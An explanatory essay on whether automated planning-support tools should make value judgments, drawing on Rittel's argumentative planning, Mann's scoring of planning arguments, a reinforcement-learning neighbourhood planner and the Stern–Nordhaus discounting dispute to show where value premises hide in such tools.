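# Whether Automated Planning-Support Tools Should Make Value Judgments

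## What a tool must assume in order to call a plan good

A planning-support tool is software that helps people compare, assess or decide on plans. It can be as simple as a scoring sheet that adds up points for competing road schemes, or as complex as a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can read a planning application and draft an assessment of it. Whenever a tool ranks one plan above another or marks a plan as acceptable, it relies on a premise about what people ought to pursue or avoid. That premise has to come from the people the plan affects, from judgments people have made before, or from the software itself, because facts about the plan do not supply it.

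*Planning support science* (Geertman and Stillwell, 2020) dates these tools to the late 1980s, when digital mapping, large computer models of cities and decision-support software converged. They arose partly because planners distrusted the large models, which sought the optimal development of a whole city and whose workings nobody could inspect. Planners wanted tools whose settings they could change. Some of these systems publish information about plans, some carry messages between citizens and local government, and some do analysis or design, such as simulating changes in land use. Until the 1970s or 1980s, government experts drew up a blueprint of the finished city. Since then, planners have come to see their work as a process that should include the opinions of residents, firms and voluntary bodies, and to admit that it is normative, meaning that it involves judgments about what is desirable.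 The newest tools take over work that officials used to do by hand. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) describes PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind developed with the UK government to handle routine planning checks.

### Planning as argument

The question of who supplies the value judgments is older than these tools. It arose in the circle around Horst Rittel (1930–1990), who trained in mathematics and physics and taught design at Ulm, Berkeley and Stuttgart. *The Structure and Evaluation of Planning Arguments* (Mann, 2010) recalls that experts had planned urban projects that turned out disastrously for the people who had to use them, and that citizens were demanding both a say and an account of the reasons. Neither cost-benefit analysis nor voting, the usual ways of deciding, gave them both. Cost-benefit analysis needed trained analysts, used a vocabulary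 that few people at a town-hall meeting had learned, and glossed over disagreements about the goals that determine what counts as a benefit. Voting required no special vocabulary, but nothing tied the vote to the arguments, so a councillor could sit through the whole debate and then vote with the party.

Rittel's answer was to treat planning as an argument among the people concerned. In his argumentative model, a question becomes an issue when participants (people whom a plan affects, or who have a right to a say in it) give incompatible answers. Each side then backs its position with arguments. The model assumes that these people know much of what a planner needs to know, that this information isn't in any textbook or data bank, and that it comes out only when they argue.

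Suppose a council proposes to turn one traffic lane on a shopping street into a bus lane. Supporters argue that bus journeys will be shorter and that fewer people will be injured on the street. Shopkeepers argue that they will lose trade. Whether the council should create the bus lane is a deontic issue, one about what ought to be. Whether the lane would shorten bus journeys is a factual-instrumental issue, one about what the plan would bring about. Participants can also reject the question. A shopkeeper might reply that the real problem is delivery vans blocking the road. Rittel thought highly of such replies because he held that many controversies ended when the parties agreed on a different view of the problem.

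*Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970) turned the model into a record-keeping scheme for political decisions, the issue-based information system, or IBIS. Its elements are topics, issues, questions of fact, positions, arguments and model problems, according to the abstract in CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*. Government agencies were testing three paper versions at the time, and work on a computerised one had begun. Later programs such as gIBIS and Zeno used the concept. An IBIS for the bus lane would list the shopkeepers' argument against the position "create it", and would open a new issue if anyone doubted that trade would fall. It would not determine how much the argument should count. Mann writes that everyone expected decisions to follow from the merit of the arguments, but that the techniques for assessing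 that merit fell far short.

### Good or bad, and no place to stop

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, gave reasons to doubt that the weighing could ever be done by calculation alone. They called the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning that they resist solution, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of chess or mathematics. Two of the ten properties they listed bear directly on what a machine can do.

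Solutions to wicked problems can be good or bad, but not true or false. No proof or experiment could show that a bus lane is the correct use of the street, because people who agree about all its effects can still disagree about whether it is an improvement. Rittel and Webber wrote that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, and that it makes no sense to talk about an optimal solution until someone imposes severe qualifications. An optimising tool needs such qualifications before it can start. *Intelli-Planner* (2026) presents a system that generates and updates urban plans by combining a language model with reinforcement learning, a technique that adjusts a program until it scores well on a chosen measure. The resulting plans are at most the best ones by that measure. This approach assumes that a city ought to want a high score, and optimising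 cannot test that assumption.

Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, meaning that nothing in the problem marks when the work is finished. Once the council has looked at journey times, injuries and trade, someone can ask about the cars that will move to the side streets, then about noise there, then about rents. An algorithm stops when it runs out of time or its score no longer improves, but a programmer chose that point for reasons outside the planning problem. If the list of effects leaves out the side streets, the result is the same as if someone had judged that those streets do not matter.

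In *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, Vermaas traces the dilemmas behind wicked problems to the institutions that handle them. He argues that no improved administrative framework or method will resolve these dilemmas, and that decision-makers should instead treat opposition as a chance to learn. On that view, even an excellent tool would not resolve the conflict over the street, but the council could change how it listens to the shopkeepers.

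### The premises of a planning argument

People at a meeting rarely state an argument in full. "The bus lane will get people to work faster" sounds complete because nearly everyone fills in the rest without noticing. Mann writes the rest out. What he calls the standard planning argument has a conclusion and three premises:

- **Conclusion:** the council ought to adopt plan X.
- **Factual-instrumental premise:** X will produce the effect Y under conditions C.
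- **Deontic premise:** the council ought to pursue Y.
- **Factual premise:** conditions C hold.

In his notation this is D(X) because FI(X REL Y | C) and D(Y) and F(C), where D stands for a deontic claim, FI for a factual-instrumental one and F for a factual one. The deontic premise, D(Y), is also called the value premise. REL, the relation between plan and effect, is usually causation, but people also argue from looser relations, for instance that a scheme "fits" the character of a town. An argument against a plan has the same parts, except that the effect is one to avoid rather than pursue.

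| Argument | Factual-instrumental premise | Factual premise | Deontic premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter bus journeys (for) | The lane will shorten bus journeys if other drivers keep out of it | Other drivers will keep out of it | Bus journeys ought to become shorter |
| Fewer injuries (for) | The lane will reduce injuries if the remaining traffic slows down | The remaining traffic will slow down | The number of injuries ought to fall |
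| Lost trade (against) | The lane will cost the shops trade if customers who drive go elsewhere | Those customers will go elsewhere | The shops ought not to lose trade |

In the argument from bus journeys, a traffic model can predict the effect on journey times, and a stopwatch can check the prediction once the lane is open. A camera can count the drivers who stray into the lane. Neither premise is certain beforehand, but it is clear what evidence would count for or against each. It is hard to say what one would measure to test the deontic premise, that bus journeys ought to become shorter. A survey might find that most residents want shorter journeys, and the council's transport strategy might list them as an objective, but getting from either fact to an "ought" takes a further premise.

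For this reason Mann avoids calling such premises "true". People debate a plan because the state of affairs it describes does not exist yet, so the proposal has nothing to correspond to. Someone who believes in moral truths can reject this argument, as Mann partly concedes, but must then explain whether a true goal guarantees a true conclusion as true facts do in an ordinary proof. Mann also rejects "probable". The word suits forecasts, but speaking of the probability of an "ought" confuses a prediction of what decision-makers will do with a claim about what they should do. Mann settles on "plausibility", a person's own degree of confidence in a premise, which can apply to both facts and goals, and uses it as the basis for a method of scoring arguments.

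The planning argument is not logically valid, because its premises can all be true without guaranteeing its conclusion. In the bus lane example, a reasonable person could accept everything in the table and would then have to conclude both that the council ought to create the lane and that it ought not to. To reach a single verdict, that person also needs weights, which are the relative importance someone gives to each deontic premise. For Mann, this importance is subjective, so a participant may find two arguments equally plausible and still let one count for far more. A tool that issues an overall verdict on the street therefore needs value judgments about which effects are worth pursuing or avoiding and about how much each one matters.

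### A ladder of machine tasks

Much of what software does in planning requires neither. Mann sorts the possible tasks into four levels, roughly by how much judgment they involve.

*Housekeeping* is the lowest rung. The software files each letter about the bus lane with its date and author, sorts the letters by issue, draws maps of the debate, prepares the forms on which participants enter their judgments, and adds up the results. *Research* means searching published studies of other bus lanes or collecting new data such as traffic counts. *Analysis* means interpreting material, such as by testing whether a difference in the counts is statistically significant, translating an engineer's report into ordinary language, or looking for contradictions. The software can also combine claims into an argument that nobody has yet made, for example when one resident has written that bus lanes make a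 street quieter and another that the street ought to be quieter. *Decision*, the top rung, means choosing a plan.

Value judgment is unavoidable on the top rung, because choosing requires some view of what is better. On the analysis rung, the need for it depends on the task. The argument about the quieter street needs no value judgment from the machine, because a resident supplied the deontic premise and the participants can still reject the argument. Mann welcomes such software but objects to software that makes "its own" assessments of plausibility and, especially, of weight. He allows a program to simulate a person's verdict, for example to explore how a new argument would change it, but only after that person has entered scores and weights for everything already under consideration.

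Even clerical tasks can involve values. A program removing duplicate comments might file "this street is dying" under lost trade. If the writer meant that the street had lost its neighbours and its life, the program has removed a value premise from the record before anyone could weigh it.

English councils now have tools at several levels of automation. Extract, as Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit* describes it, turns paper maps and scanned documents into structured data, which is an administrative task. Augmented Planning Decisions, which Barnet, Camden and Dorset were testing in June 2026, collects relevant information, makes a provisional assessment and drafts the foundations of a report. It covers the work from research up to the decision itself, but under the government's plan a qualified planning officer will review and approve every assessment before a decision is made, according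 to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*. Still, a provisional assessment that a loft conversion is acceptable already applies some standard of acceptability, whether that standard came from a document or a person.

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) surveys several research prototypes that go further, including one in which simulated residents evaluate a proposal in real time while a planner program keeps revising it in response. In that design, the simulated residents make the value judgments during analysis, and no actual resident has made them.

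### Deriving, deferring and taking a position

A tool that needs deontic premises and weights can get them by three routes.

*Deriving* means inferring them from recorded human judgments, such as past decisions, ratings, survey answers or choices between two cases. For the bus lane, a program might use the council's earlier decisions on street schemes to estimate how much lost trade its members have been willing to accept for a given saving in journey time.

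*Deferring* means leaving the premises and weights to the participants. A bus passenger, a shopkeeper and a side-street resident would each enter what they think the council should pursue on the street and how much it matters to them, and the tool would only process those entries.

A tool *takes a position* when the tool itself asserts what people ought to pursue, or how much it matters. For example, a language model takes a position if its draft report states that preventing injuries on the street outweighs the shops' loss of trade, and the statement is not based on any participant's entry or identifiable set of recorded judgments.

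A single tool can use more than one route. It might let participants name the goals for the street and then infer the weights from the council's past votes.

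## Finding the value judgments already built into a tool

Before choosing among these routes, a council needs to know which value judgments its tool already contains. Most tools contain several that nobody remembers choosing, because a programmer had to enter some number to make the software run. A setting carries a value judgment if two people who agree about everything the plan will cause could still disagree about what the setting should be.

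An auditor should look in at least six places.

| Where to look | What to look for | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects modelled | Harms and benefits with no variable of their own, which therefore count for nothing | Compare the tool's outputs with the objections in letters and at hearings |
| System boundary | Streets, groups or years that lie outside the model | Add one more street or decade and run the tool again |
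| What the tool optimises | A measurable stand-in for a goal, such as distance for access | Describe a plan that would get a perfect score, and ask whether anyone would want it |
| Default weights | Numbers that no user entered, including a weight of 1 | Change the weight until the ranking of plans flips, and report that value |
| Thresholds | Cut-offs that turn an uncertain estimate into a warning or a pass | Work out how bad each kind of error must be for the cut-off to make sense |
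| Discounting | A yearly rate that shrinks later effects | Recalculate at several rates, and report the one at which the ranking flips |

The choice of a model's boundary is easy to miss as a value judgment because it looks technical. Mann (2020), in *Evaluation in a Systems Perspective of Planning*, observes that modellers set the boundary at the outermost component they consider significant. They can perhaps measure how strongly one part of a system has affected another, but they have to judge how strong an effect must be to be included, and different people will judge differently. A traffic engineer might end the bus lane model at the two nearest junctions, while someone who lives on a side street would want that street included.

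An optimising tool also assumes that a high score is worth having. Mann objects in *The necessity of information technology assistance* that this assumption bypasses what the people concerned value and where they disagree.

### A neighbourhood laid out for a score

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, published the scoring formulas of a system that lays out neighbourhoods of a few square kilometres, so anyone can audit it. The program places one block at a time, such as a school or an office, and receives a score when the layout is complete. Over more than a million attempts it shifts towards layouts that score well. The formula for land use is

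score = α × Service + Ecology.

*Service* covers five needs: education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. For each residential zone, the program calculates the share of these needs that a facility less than 500 metres away can meet, and averages the result over all zones. *Ecology* is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space. α is the weight of Service relative to Ecology. A separate formula scores roads higher for density, connectivity and moderate spacing.

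The Service formula is based on the idea of the 15-minute city, in which residents can reach daily services within a quarter of an hour on foot or by bicycle. Turning that idea into a formula required several choices. The researchers treated 500 metres as a 15-minute walk, although most adults cover that distance in six or seven minutes. They measured it in a straight line, so a railway between a home and a school makes no difference. The cutoff is absolute, so moving a school from 490 to 510 metres away reduces its contribution from full to zero. Because the formula averages over zones, a zone of forty houses counts as much as a zone of four hundred flats. The formula also doesn't include whether the school has places for the local children.

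The program labels any land left over at the end as open space, so leaving plots empty can raise the ecology score. According to the supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, the program learned to leave vacant plots in different parts of the neighbourhood when ecology carried more weight.

Users make other value judgments outside the formula when they set how many facilities of each type the system must place. When Zheng and colleagues raised that number from two to four in one Beijing neighbourhood, the average share of residential blocks within reach of a service rose from about 30 to 55 per cent. In the same neighbourhood, the system's layout scored seven percentage points higher on Service than the average human planner's. Deciding how many schools and clinics a district should have therefore matters at least as much as deciding where to put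 them.

The weight α, which multiplies the Service score before it is added to the Ecology score, can determine which plan ranks first. The researchers produced a "life-circle" plan with α at 2 and more facilities, and a "green" plan with α at 0.5 and more parks. The life-circle plan scored 0.71 on Service and 0.60 on Ecology, and the green plan scored 0.43 and 0.89. With α at 1, the plans are nearly tied, with totals of 1.31 and 1.32. The ranking flips when α is about 1.04. Someone who gives Service a higher weight than that should prefer the life-circle plan, and someone who gives it a lower weight should prefer the green plan, even if both are right about every distance.

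### What the contest with human planners measured

Zheng and colleagues invited eight professional planners from Britain and China to redesign two Beijing neighbourhoods, Huilongguan and Dahongmen. The planners had the same starting conditions and requirements as the program, and the researchers scored everyone's plans on Service and Ecology. In Dahongmen the program scored 0.75 on Service against 0.66 for the best human, and 0.90 on Ecology against 0.78. In Huilongguan it led on Ecology, 0.73 to 0.62, but according to the supplement it tied with the best planner on Service, at 0.71.

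This is good evidence that the program is better than people at searching for high scores, but it can't show that the program plans better, because the contest used the same measures the program had trained on. Planners got no credit for putting shops beside a metro station or keeping a quiet street quiet. The contest covered only land use, because the real neighbourhoods already had their roads.

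The researchers also ran a blind test that did not depend on the formulas. One hundred designers with postgraduate-level training compared ten pairs of plans. Each pair had one plan by a human and one by the program, both following a concept people had sketched beforehand. Votes split fairly evenly on most pairs, though the program won two of them by 76 to 24 and 85 to 15. The program's plans therefore did not look absurd to professionals. But the test is weak evidence of what the plans would be like to live in, since the judges were designers looking at drawings, and no resident of either neighbourhood voted.

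Zheng and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that they left out hundreds of practical rules in most experiments, and that real planning must deal with land ownership, rights of way, segregation and gentrification. One omitted rule was that schools should not be next to hospitals, which planners follow to protect pupils' health. Without that rule, the trained program placed schools next to hospitals. Once the researchers blocked such placements and continued the training, the program separated them, and its scores rose from 0.639 to 0.640 for Service and from 0.715 to 0.749 for Ecology.

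People also dispute the goal of a 15-minute city. *AI improves the design of urban communities* (Santi, 2023), a commentary on the system, cites an essay by the economist Edward Glaeser, who in its title calls the 15-minute city "a dead end" and demands cities of opportunity for everyone. Two years after the original paper, Zheng, Xu and colleagues named segregation as a risk of the concept in *Urban planning in the era of large language models*. The Service score would not reveal segregation, because its formula has no term for who lives where.

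### More terms in the score

Later systems added some of the missing terms. *Intelli-Planner* keeps the 500-metre cut-off and adds economy, equity and the satisfaction of simulated stakeholders. It weights all five measures equally, which is also a value judgment. Its equity measure is based on the difference in distance to a school or hospital between the farthest home and the nearest. If every home were two kilometres from the nearest hospital, that difference would be zero and the hospital part of the equity score would be perfect. Someone who cares about the worst-off resident would want a different formula.

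Its targets also contain a value judgment. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, proposes what share of the land should go to parks, offices and other uses, and the ecology and economy scores measure how closely a plan matches those proposals. In tests on districts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, randomly assigned land uses always earned a higher total than the existing district, for example 3.58 against 3.21 in Madrid. The developers suggest that plans made decades ago may not fit present goals, but the total may instead mostly reflect agreement with the targets. The simulated stakeholders gave the existing district a higher satisfaction score than the random one in all three cities, though their ratings may be weak evidence.

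In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, Zhou and Jin (2024) had language models play a planner and thousands of residents. The residents discuss a draft plan, and the planner then revises it. Zhou, Lin and Li (2024) report in *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* that a system of this type surpassed human experts on satisfaction and inclusion. Those gains depend on whether the simulated residents want what real residents want. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) puts this work under the heading "participatory planning", so an auditor should check how many people took part.

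In *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) shift control of the settings to the planner. They point out that the 2023 system ignores the permitted building density of each plot and the cost of redeveloping land already in use. Their own system scores density, variety of uses, use of transit capacity and reconstruction cost, and they tested it on two station areas in Shanghai. A planner draws the boundary, sets the legal constraints and the weights, and can accept, alter or reject the results. This lets the planner see and change several judgments that were hidden before. However, the four objectives still come from the system's designers, and the starting weights in Shanghai came from the research literature, so a planner who keeps the defaults adopts other people's priorities.

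### What a loss in a hundred years is worth today

Tools that add up costs and benefits over time usually discount, counting an effect for less the later it occurs. At a yearly rate r, a loss L that falls t years from now has a present value of L/(1 + r)^t. Over a century, the rate can affect the result more than everything else in the model, even though it can look like an accounting detail.

The best-known dispute about it concerns climate change. The Stern Review (2006), *The Economics of Climate Change*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, called for strong and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this conclusion depended on an extremely low discount rate. Both built the rate from the same formula:

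r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, which measures how much less a person's welfare counts merely because it comes later. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people grow richer. The growth rate is a forecast, while δ and η are value judgments about how much we owe to later people and to poorer ones, respectively.

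Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2, and growth in his model is roughly 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time from Stern's value to Nordhaus's shows how much each affects the present value of a loss of 1 million in 100 years.

| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
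|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249,000 |
| Raise δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 63,000 |
| Raise η as well | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 18,000 |
| Nordhaus (raise g as well) | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 4,700 |

The same loss is worth about 53 times as much on Stern's assumptions as on Nordhaus's. Switching only δ and η from Stern's values to Nordhaus's, with the same economic forecast, cuts the loss's value by a factor of almost 14. A measure that costs 50,000 now and prevents the loss would pass easily at Stern's discount rate and fail badly at Nordhaus's. The measure breaks even at a rate of about 3 per cent. If a tool prints this figure beside its verdict, readers who would choose a different rate can check whether they disagree with the verdict.

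Stern argued for a δ close to zero on the grounds that being born later is no reason to count for less. He kept the 0.1 per cent to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive to suffer the loss. Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched what people earn on investments, and accused Stern of imposing a planner's ethics on everyone else. He had a point about cost, because if money invested elsewhere earns 5.5 per cent, a fund could leave later generations better off than a climate measure with a lower return, but only if somebody sets up the fund and passes it on. Market returns also reflect how people trade off their own spending over time, and Nordhaus needs a further premise to connect this with what people owe to strangers who are not yet born. His method is therefore a case of deriving, and the rate still depends on a value judgment even though it comes from a market.

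### When the evidence is good enough

Someone might accept all this and still hope to keep the forecasts free of values. Philosophers of science call this the value-free ideal. It allows moral and political values to influence which questions scientists study and how they treat research subjects, but not the decision about whether the evidence supports a hypothesis.

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments in their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting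 a true one is called inductive risk.

Every threshold in a planning-support tool contains a judgment about how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Suppose a model puts the probability that the bus lane will increase injuries on the side streets at 30 per cent, and the tool displays a warning only above 50 per cent. Let p be the probability of danger, M the harm from a missed danger and F the harm from a needless warning. Warning is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when p exceeds F/(F + M). A threshold of 50 per cent therefore makes sense only if both errors are equally bad. If missing a danger to pedestrians is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10 per cent, and the warning should appear. An auditor can use the formula to calculate the ratio of M to F that any threshold implies, then ask the council whether it accepts that ratio.

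Heather Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) extended the argument from the final verdict to earlier steps, such as choosing a method and classifying the data. In an example from her work on dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the doubtful growths as cancerous makes a false alarm more likely but a missed danger less likely. Accident records contain similar cases, such as a cyclist's fall that may have involved a car. Douglas argued that values may help to settle how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a result is never a reason to accept it.

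Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others act on it. Jeffrey added that no single standard of acceptance could be right, because people use one hypothesis for many purposes. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children. Jeffrey's advice is sound for a planning tool. If the screen shows "30 per cent" instead of just omitting a warning, the pedestrian and the shopkeeper can each decide how to weigh the two errors.

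Rudner had anticipated this argument and objected that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the probability. I think Jeffrey can answer that, because having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. Douglas's point is harder to answer, because the 30 per cent came from accident records that someone had cleaned and a model that someone had simplified, and nobody can attach a probability to every such step and report them all.

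Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) recommends hedging. Analysts can weaken a finding, by giving a range or stating conditions, until nobody could reasonably doubt it. "Injuries on the side streets could rise if traffic there grows by a fifth" may be as safe to assert as an everyday fact, and then no plausible view about how bad an error would be could change whether to assert it. This works for many single statements, but a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to help a council decide. Choosing where to stop widening it means weighing the risk of error against the risk of saying nothing useful. Hedging also doesn't settle which subjects to cover, so a carefully hedged forecast of bus journey times still leaves out the side streets.

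Both replies therefore remove some of the value judgments in a forecast, but not all of them. Neither works for an optimising program, which needs a single score before it can start.

### What refraining can still mean

Every tool that ranks plans has value judgments built into it, and choosing not to rank them is also a value judgment. Developers can still avoid imposing these judgments on users. For each setting that reflects a value judgment, users should be able to see who chose it and why, change it, and check whether the change affects the result.

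Much of this work consists of reporting conditional results. "The green plan scores higher if Service counts for less than 1.04 times as much as Ecology" follows from the measurements, and people with opposite priorities can both accept it, whereas "The green plan is better" favours one set of priorities. The same is true of "the measure pays for itself at any discount rate below 3 per cent", which also follows from the measurements. Such statements still depend on the definitions of Service and of the loss, so the tool has to print those definitions alongside them.

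One sentence can state the conditions under which a plan ranks first when there are two objectives, but with five objectives, a discount rate and a dozen thresholds, there are too many conditions for anyone to follow. Asking a town-hall meeting to set every number would be no better than hiding the numbers. It is more practical to vary the settings, separately and in combination, and show people the ones that change which plan ranks first. If the bus lane ranks first at every discount rate that anyone has defended, the council does not need to debate the rate.

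Varying a tool's settings can test only the choices that have a setting. If the modeller left the side streets out of the model, changing the weights will not add them, so the auditor has to ask the people who live there.

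## Having participants score and weigh the value premises

Residents of the side streets can name effects that a modeller left out and say how much those effects matter to them. A tool defers when it leaves both tasks to the participants. Mann set out the most detailed procedure for this in his 2010 article on planning arguments. He intended it for small to medium-sized local issues, where citizens have a few months to contribute and a local authority makes the final decision.

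### From letters to a scoring form

The procedure starts when a planning office invites comments on a plan, a problem or just a question that might become controversial. Staff file every letter, email, phone call and remark at a meeting in its original wording. They then rewrite the contributions as standard planning arguments, with the premises spelled out, in a condensed file. Each argument appears there once, with a reference to everyone who made it, so fifty letters about lost trade become one entry. The office publishes the condensed file as it grows, ideally with a diagram of the issues, so people can see what is missing.

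*Exploring AI supported Citizen Argumentation on Urban Participation Platforms* (2023) describes a program that gives citizens feedback on their drafts before they submit them. The feedback made their contributions better argued and easier to understand.

When few new points are arriving, the office sends participants a form. They may begin with an offhand score for the whole plan, to compare later with their considered score. They then score the plausibility of every premise from −1 to +1. Zero means "don't know", which differs from a probability of 50 per cent, because someone who gives a coin a 50 per cent chance of heads knows a good deal about the coin. They also score the reasoning rule, the step from the premises to the conclusion, since an argument that a scheme "fits" the town may be shakier than one about what it will cause. Finally, each participant divides a total weight of 1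 among all the effects anyone has mentioned. The group can discuss the weights, but everyone keeps their own.

The office calculates the results and sends each participant their own scores. It also publishes whatever group statistics the participants have agreed on and suggests where the plan needs more evidence or a change. The round repeats until the arguments and scores settle. The council then decides under its ordinary rules, using the results as a guideline.

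### From scores to a verdict

To find out how plausible an argument is to a participant, Mann offers two functions. One multiplies the scores:

argument plausibility = pl(FI) × pl(D) × pl(R)

Here pl means plausibility, FI is the factual-instrumental premise, D the deontic premise and R the reasoning rule. If the argument depends on a condition, such as other drivers keeping out of the lane, the score for that factual premise becomes a fourth factor. The other function takes the lowest score:

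argument plausibility = min{pl(FI), pl(D), pl(R)}

Either result then combines with w, the participant's weight for the deontic premise:

argument weight = argument plausibility × w

proposal score = the sum of all the argument weights

Suppose Ana commutes by bus and Ben owns a shop on the street where the council wants its bus lane. Both accept the reasoning rule completely, so pl(R) is 1, and their factual scores already reflect any doubts about the conditions. The form phrases every deontic premise as something to pursue, so the premise about trade is "the shops ought to lose trade". Both score it at −0.8, and the argument therefore counts against the plan.

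| | Bus journeys | Injuries | Trade | Proposal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual-instrumental premise | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Deontic premise | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.8 | |
| Argument plausibility (product) | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.40 | |
| Ana's weights | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Ana's argument weights | 0.216 | 0.300 | −0.080 | **0.436** |
| Ben's weights | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | |
| Ben's argument weights | 0.072 | 0.120 | −0.280 | **−0.088** |

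Ana's score favours the lane and Ben's is slightly against it, although they agree on every premise. A traffic study that confirmed the forecasts would not change either score, but a change to the plan might. Suppose the council adds loading bays, and Ben lowers his score for the claim that trade will fall, from 0.5 to 0.2. The trade argument then shrinks to −0.16 and his proposal score rises to 0.080, so he leans towards the plan even though he cares about the shops as much as before.

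Mann expects this kind of analysis to be more useful than the final scores, and warns that a group average would hide the disagreement. When participants score a premise very differently, the difference is worth discussing. When they score a premise near zero but give its effect a high weight, the office should look for better evidence. Close agreement can spare everyone a repetitive debate, though it may also be a sign of groupthink.

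The scores also make it easier to hold politicians to account. If a councillor's own entries give a plan a strongly negative score and the councillor then votes for it, colleagues can ask why. The councillor may have a good reason that nobody had raised, which should then be added to the file.

The product of the scores falls with every doubtful premise, so three scores of 0.8 give 0.51 and four give 0.41. Mann accepts this as a realistic reminder that each premise needs support. The minimum of several positive scores is never lower than their product, so it is the more lenient function for arguments in favour of a plan. Mann, however, calls it the more severe one, on the principle that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. *Policy as Argument*, an earlier paper on ill-structured decisions, also used plausibility to find the weakest links in an argument.

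The minimum gives the wrong result for arguments against a plan. The lowest of 0.5, −0.8 and 1 is −0.8, so the doubt about whether trade will fall has no effect, and Ben's proposal score drops to −0.36. Even if he had no idea whether trade would fall, and entered 0, the argument would still count at −0.8. A tool that offers the minimum should find the smallest score ignoring signs, then restore the minus sign, which gives −0.5.

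### Why the tool enters no scores of its own

The software can do all of these sums without making its own assessments. In 2010, Mann objected to software that does make them, specifically expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. Such a system is reliable only if its facts and rules don't contradict each other, but planning debates are full of contradictions. The stored information is also incomplete, because nobody can know beforehand how a plan will affect people or how they will react.

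The point about contradictions is weaker now, because a language model can produce a possibly sensible assessment from a file of conflicting letters. The point about incompleteness still holds for anything nobody has written down yet.

In *The necessity of information technology assistance*, Mann argues that participants should score and weigh the value premises themselves, however good the software is. Anyone who claims to decide on behalf of other people has to show that the decision follows from how those people would have judged the matter, and software could produce wise scores that don't reflect the participants' own judgments. Those judgments also change during the discussion, since people argue partly to change each other's minds. If Ben hears from a neighbour who was knocked down outside his shop, he may give injuries more weight, and a verdict that a program computed for him a month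 earlier would no longer represent him.

Weights are the clearest case of numbers that an analyst can check only with the participant. The analyst can compare Ana's 0.8 for bus journeys with a traffic model, but has to ask Ben about his 0.7 on trade.

The simulation that Mann permits stays within this limit. Suppose Ana has scored everything on the form, and a resident then adds that the lane will push cars into the side streets and make them more dangerous. The tool can calculate the result if she scored the claim at 0.6 and the danger at −0.9, which gives an argument plausibility of −0.54. If her other weights shrink in proportion to make room, her proposal score turns negative only when the new argument takes more than about 45 per cent of the total weight. The tool leaves Ana to decide whether side-street danger matters that much to her.

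### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Suppose Ben comes to doubt that the lane will cost the shops anything, and scores that claim at −0.5 while still scoring lost trade at −0.8. The product is +0.40, and his weight of 0.7 turns it into 0.28 in favour of the lane. His proposal score rises to 0.472, higher than Ana's. But his doubt about lost trade only removes his reason to oppose the lane, without giving him a reason to want it. With the trade argument at zero, his score would be 0.192.

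Mann recognises the problem and wants the participant to decide whether such an argument counts for the plan, against it or not at all. If Ben's −0.5 means that he expects trade to grow, it makes sense to count the argument in favour. If he expects no change, it should not count. If participants weren't asked to decide this, a supporter could list a dozen harms that nobody believes in, and each one with any weight would count as a benefit. A single negative score can also mislead. If someone who doubts that the lane will speed up the buses enters −0.6, the formula treats the argument as a reason against the lane, as if that person expected slower buses.

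Overlapping arguments cause a different distortion. Ben's weights are equivalent to 10 points for bus journeys, 20 for injuries and 70 for trade. Suppose one person adds that commuters will get to work sooner, and another adds that passengers will waste less of their day. Both arguments restate the one about shorter journeys and have the same plausibility of 0.72. If Ben also gives each of them 10 points, and the tool rescales the weights to sum to 1, his proposal score rises from −0.088 to 0.047. He then appears to support the lane because the form lists the same benefit three times.

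Staff can prevent this by merging the entries, but they risk merging distinct concerns. A method from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for comparing options on several conflicting objectives, can help them check which entries to merge. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British public sector, recommends listing what people need rather than the ways of getting it, and asking "why" until the underlying objective is clear. If passengers want shorter journeys only because they want to get to work sooner, the form should have one entry for both.

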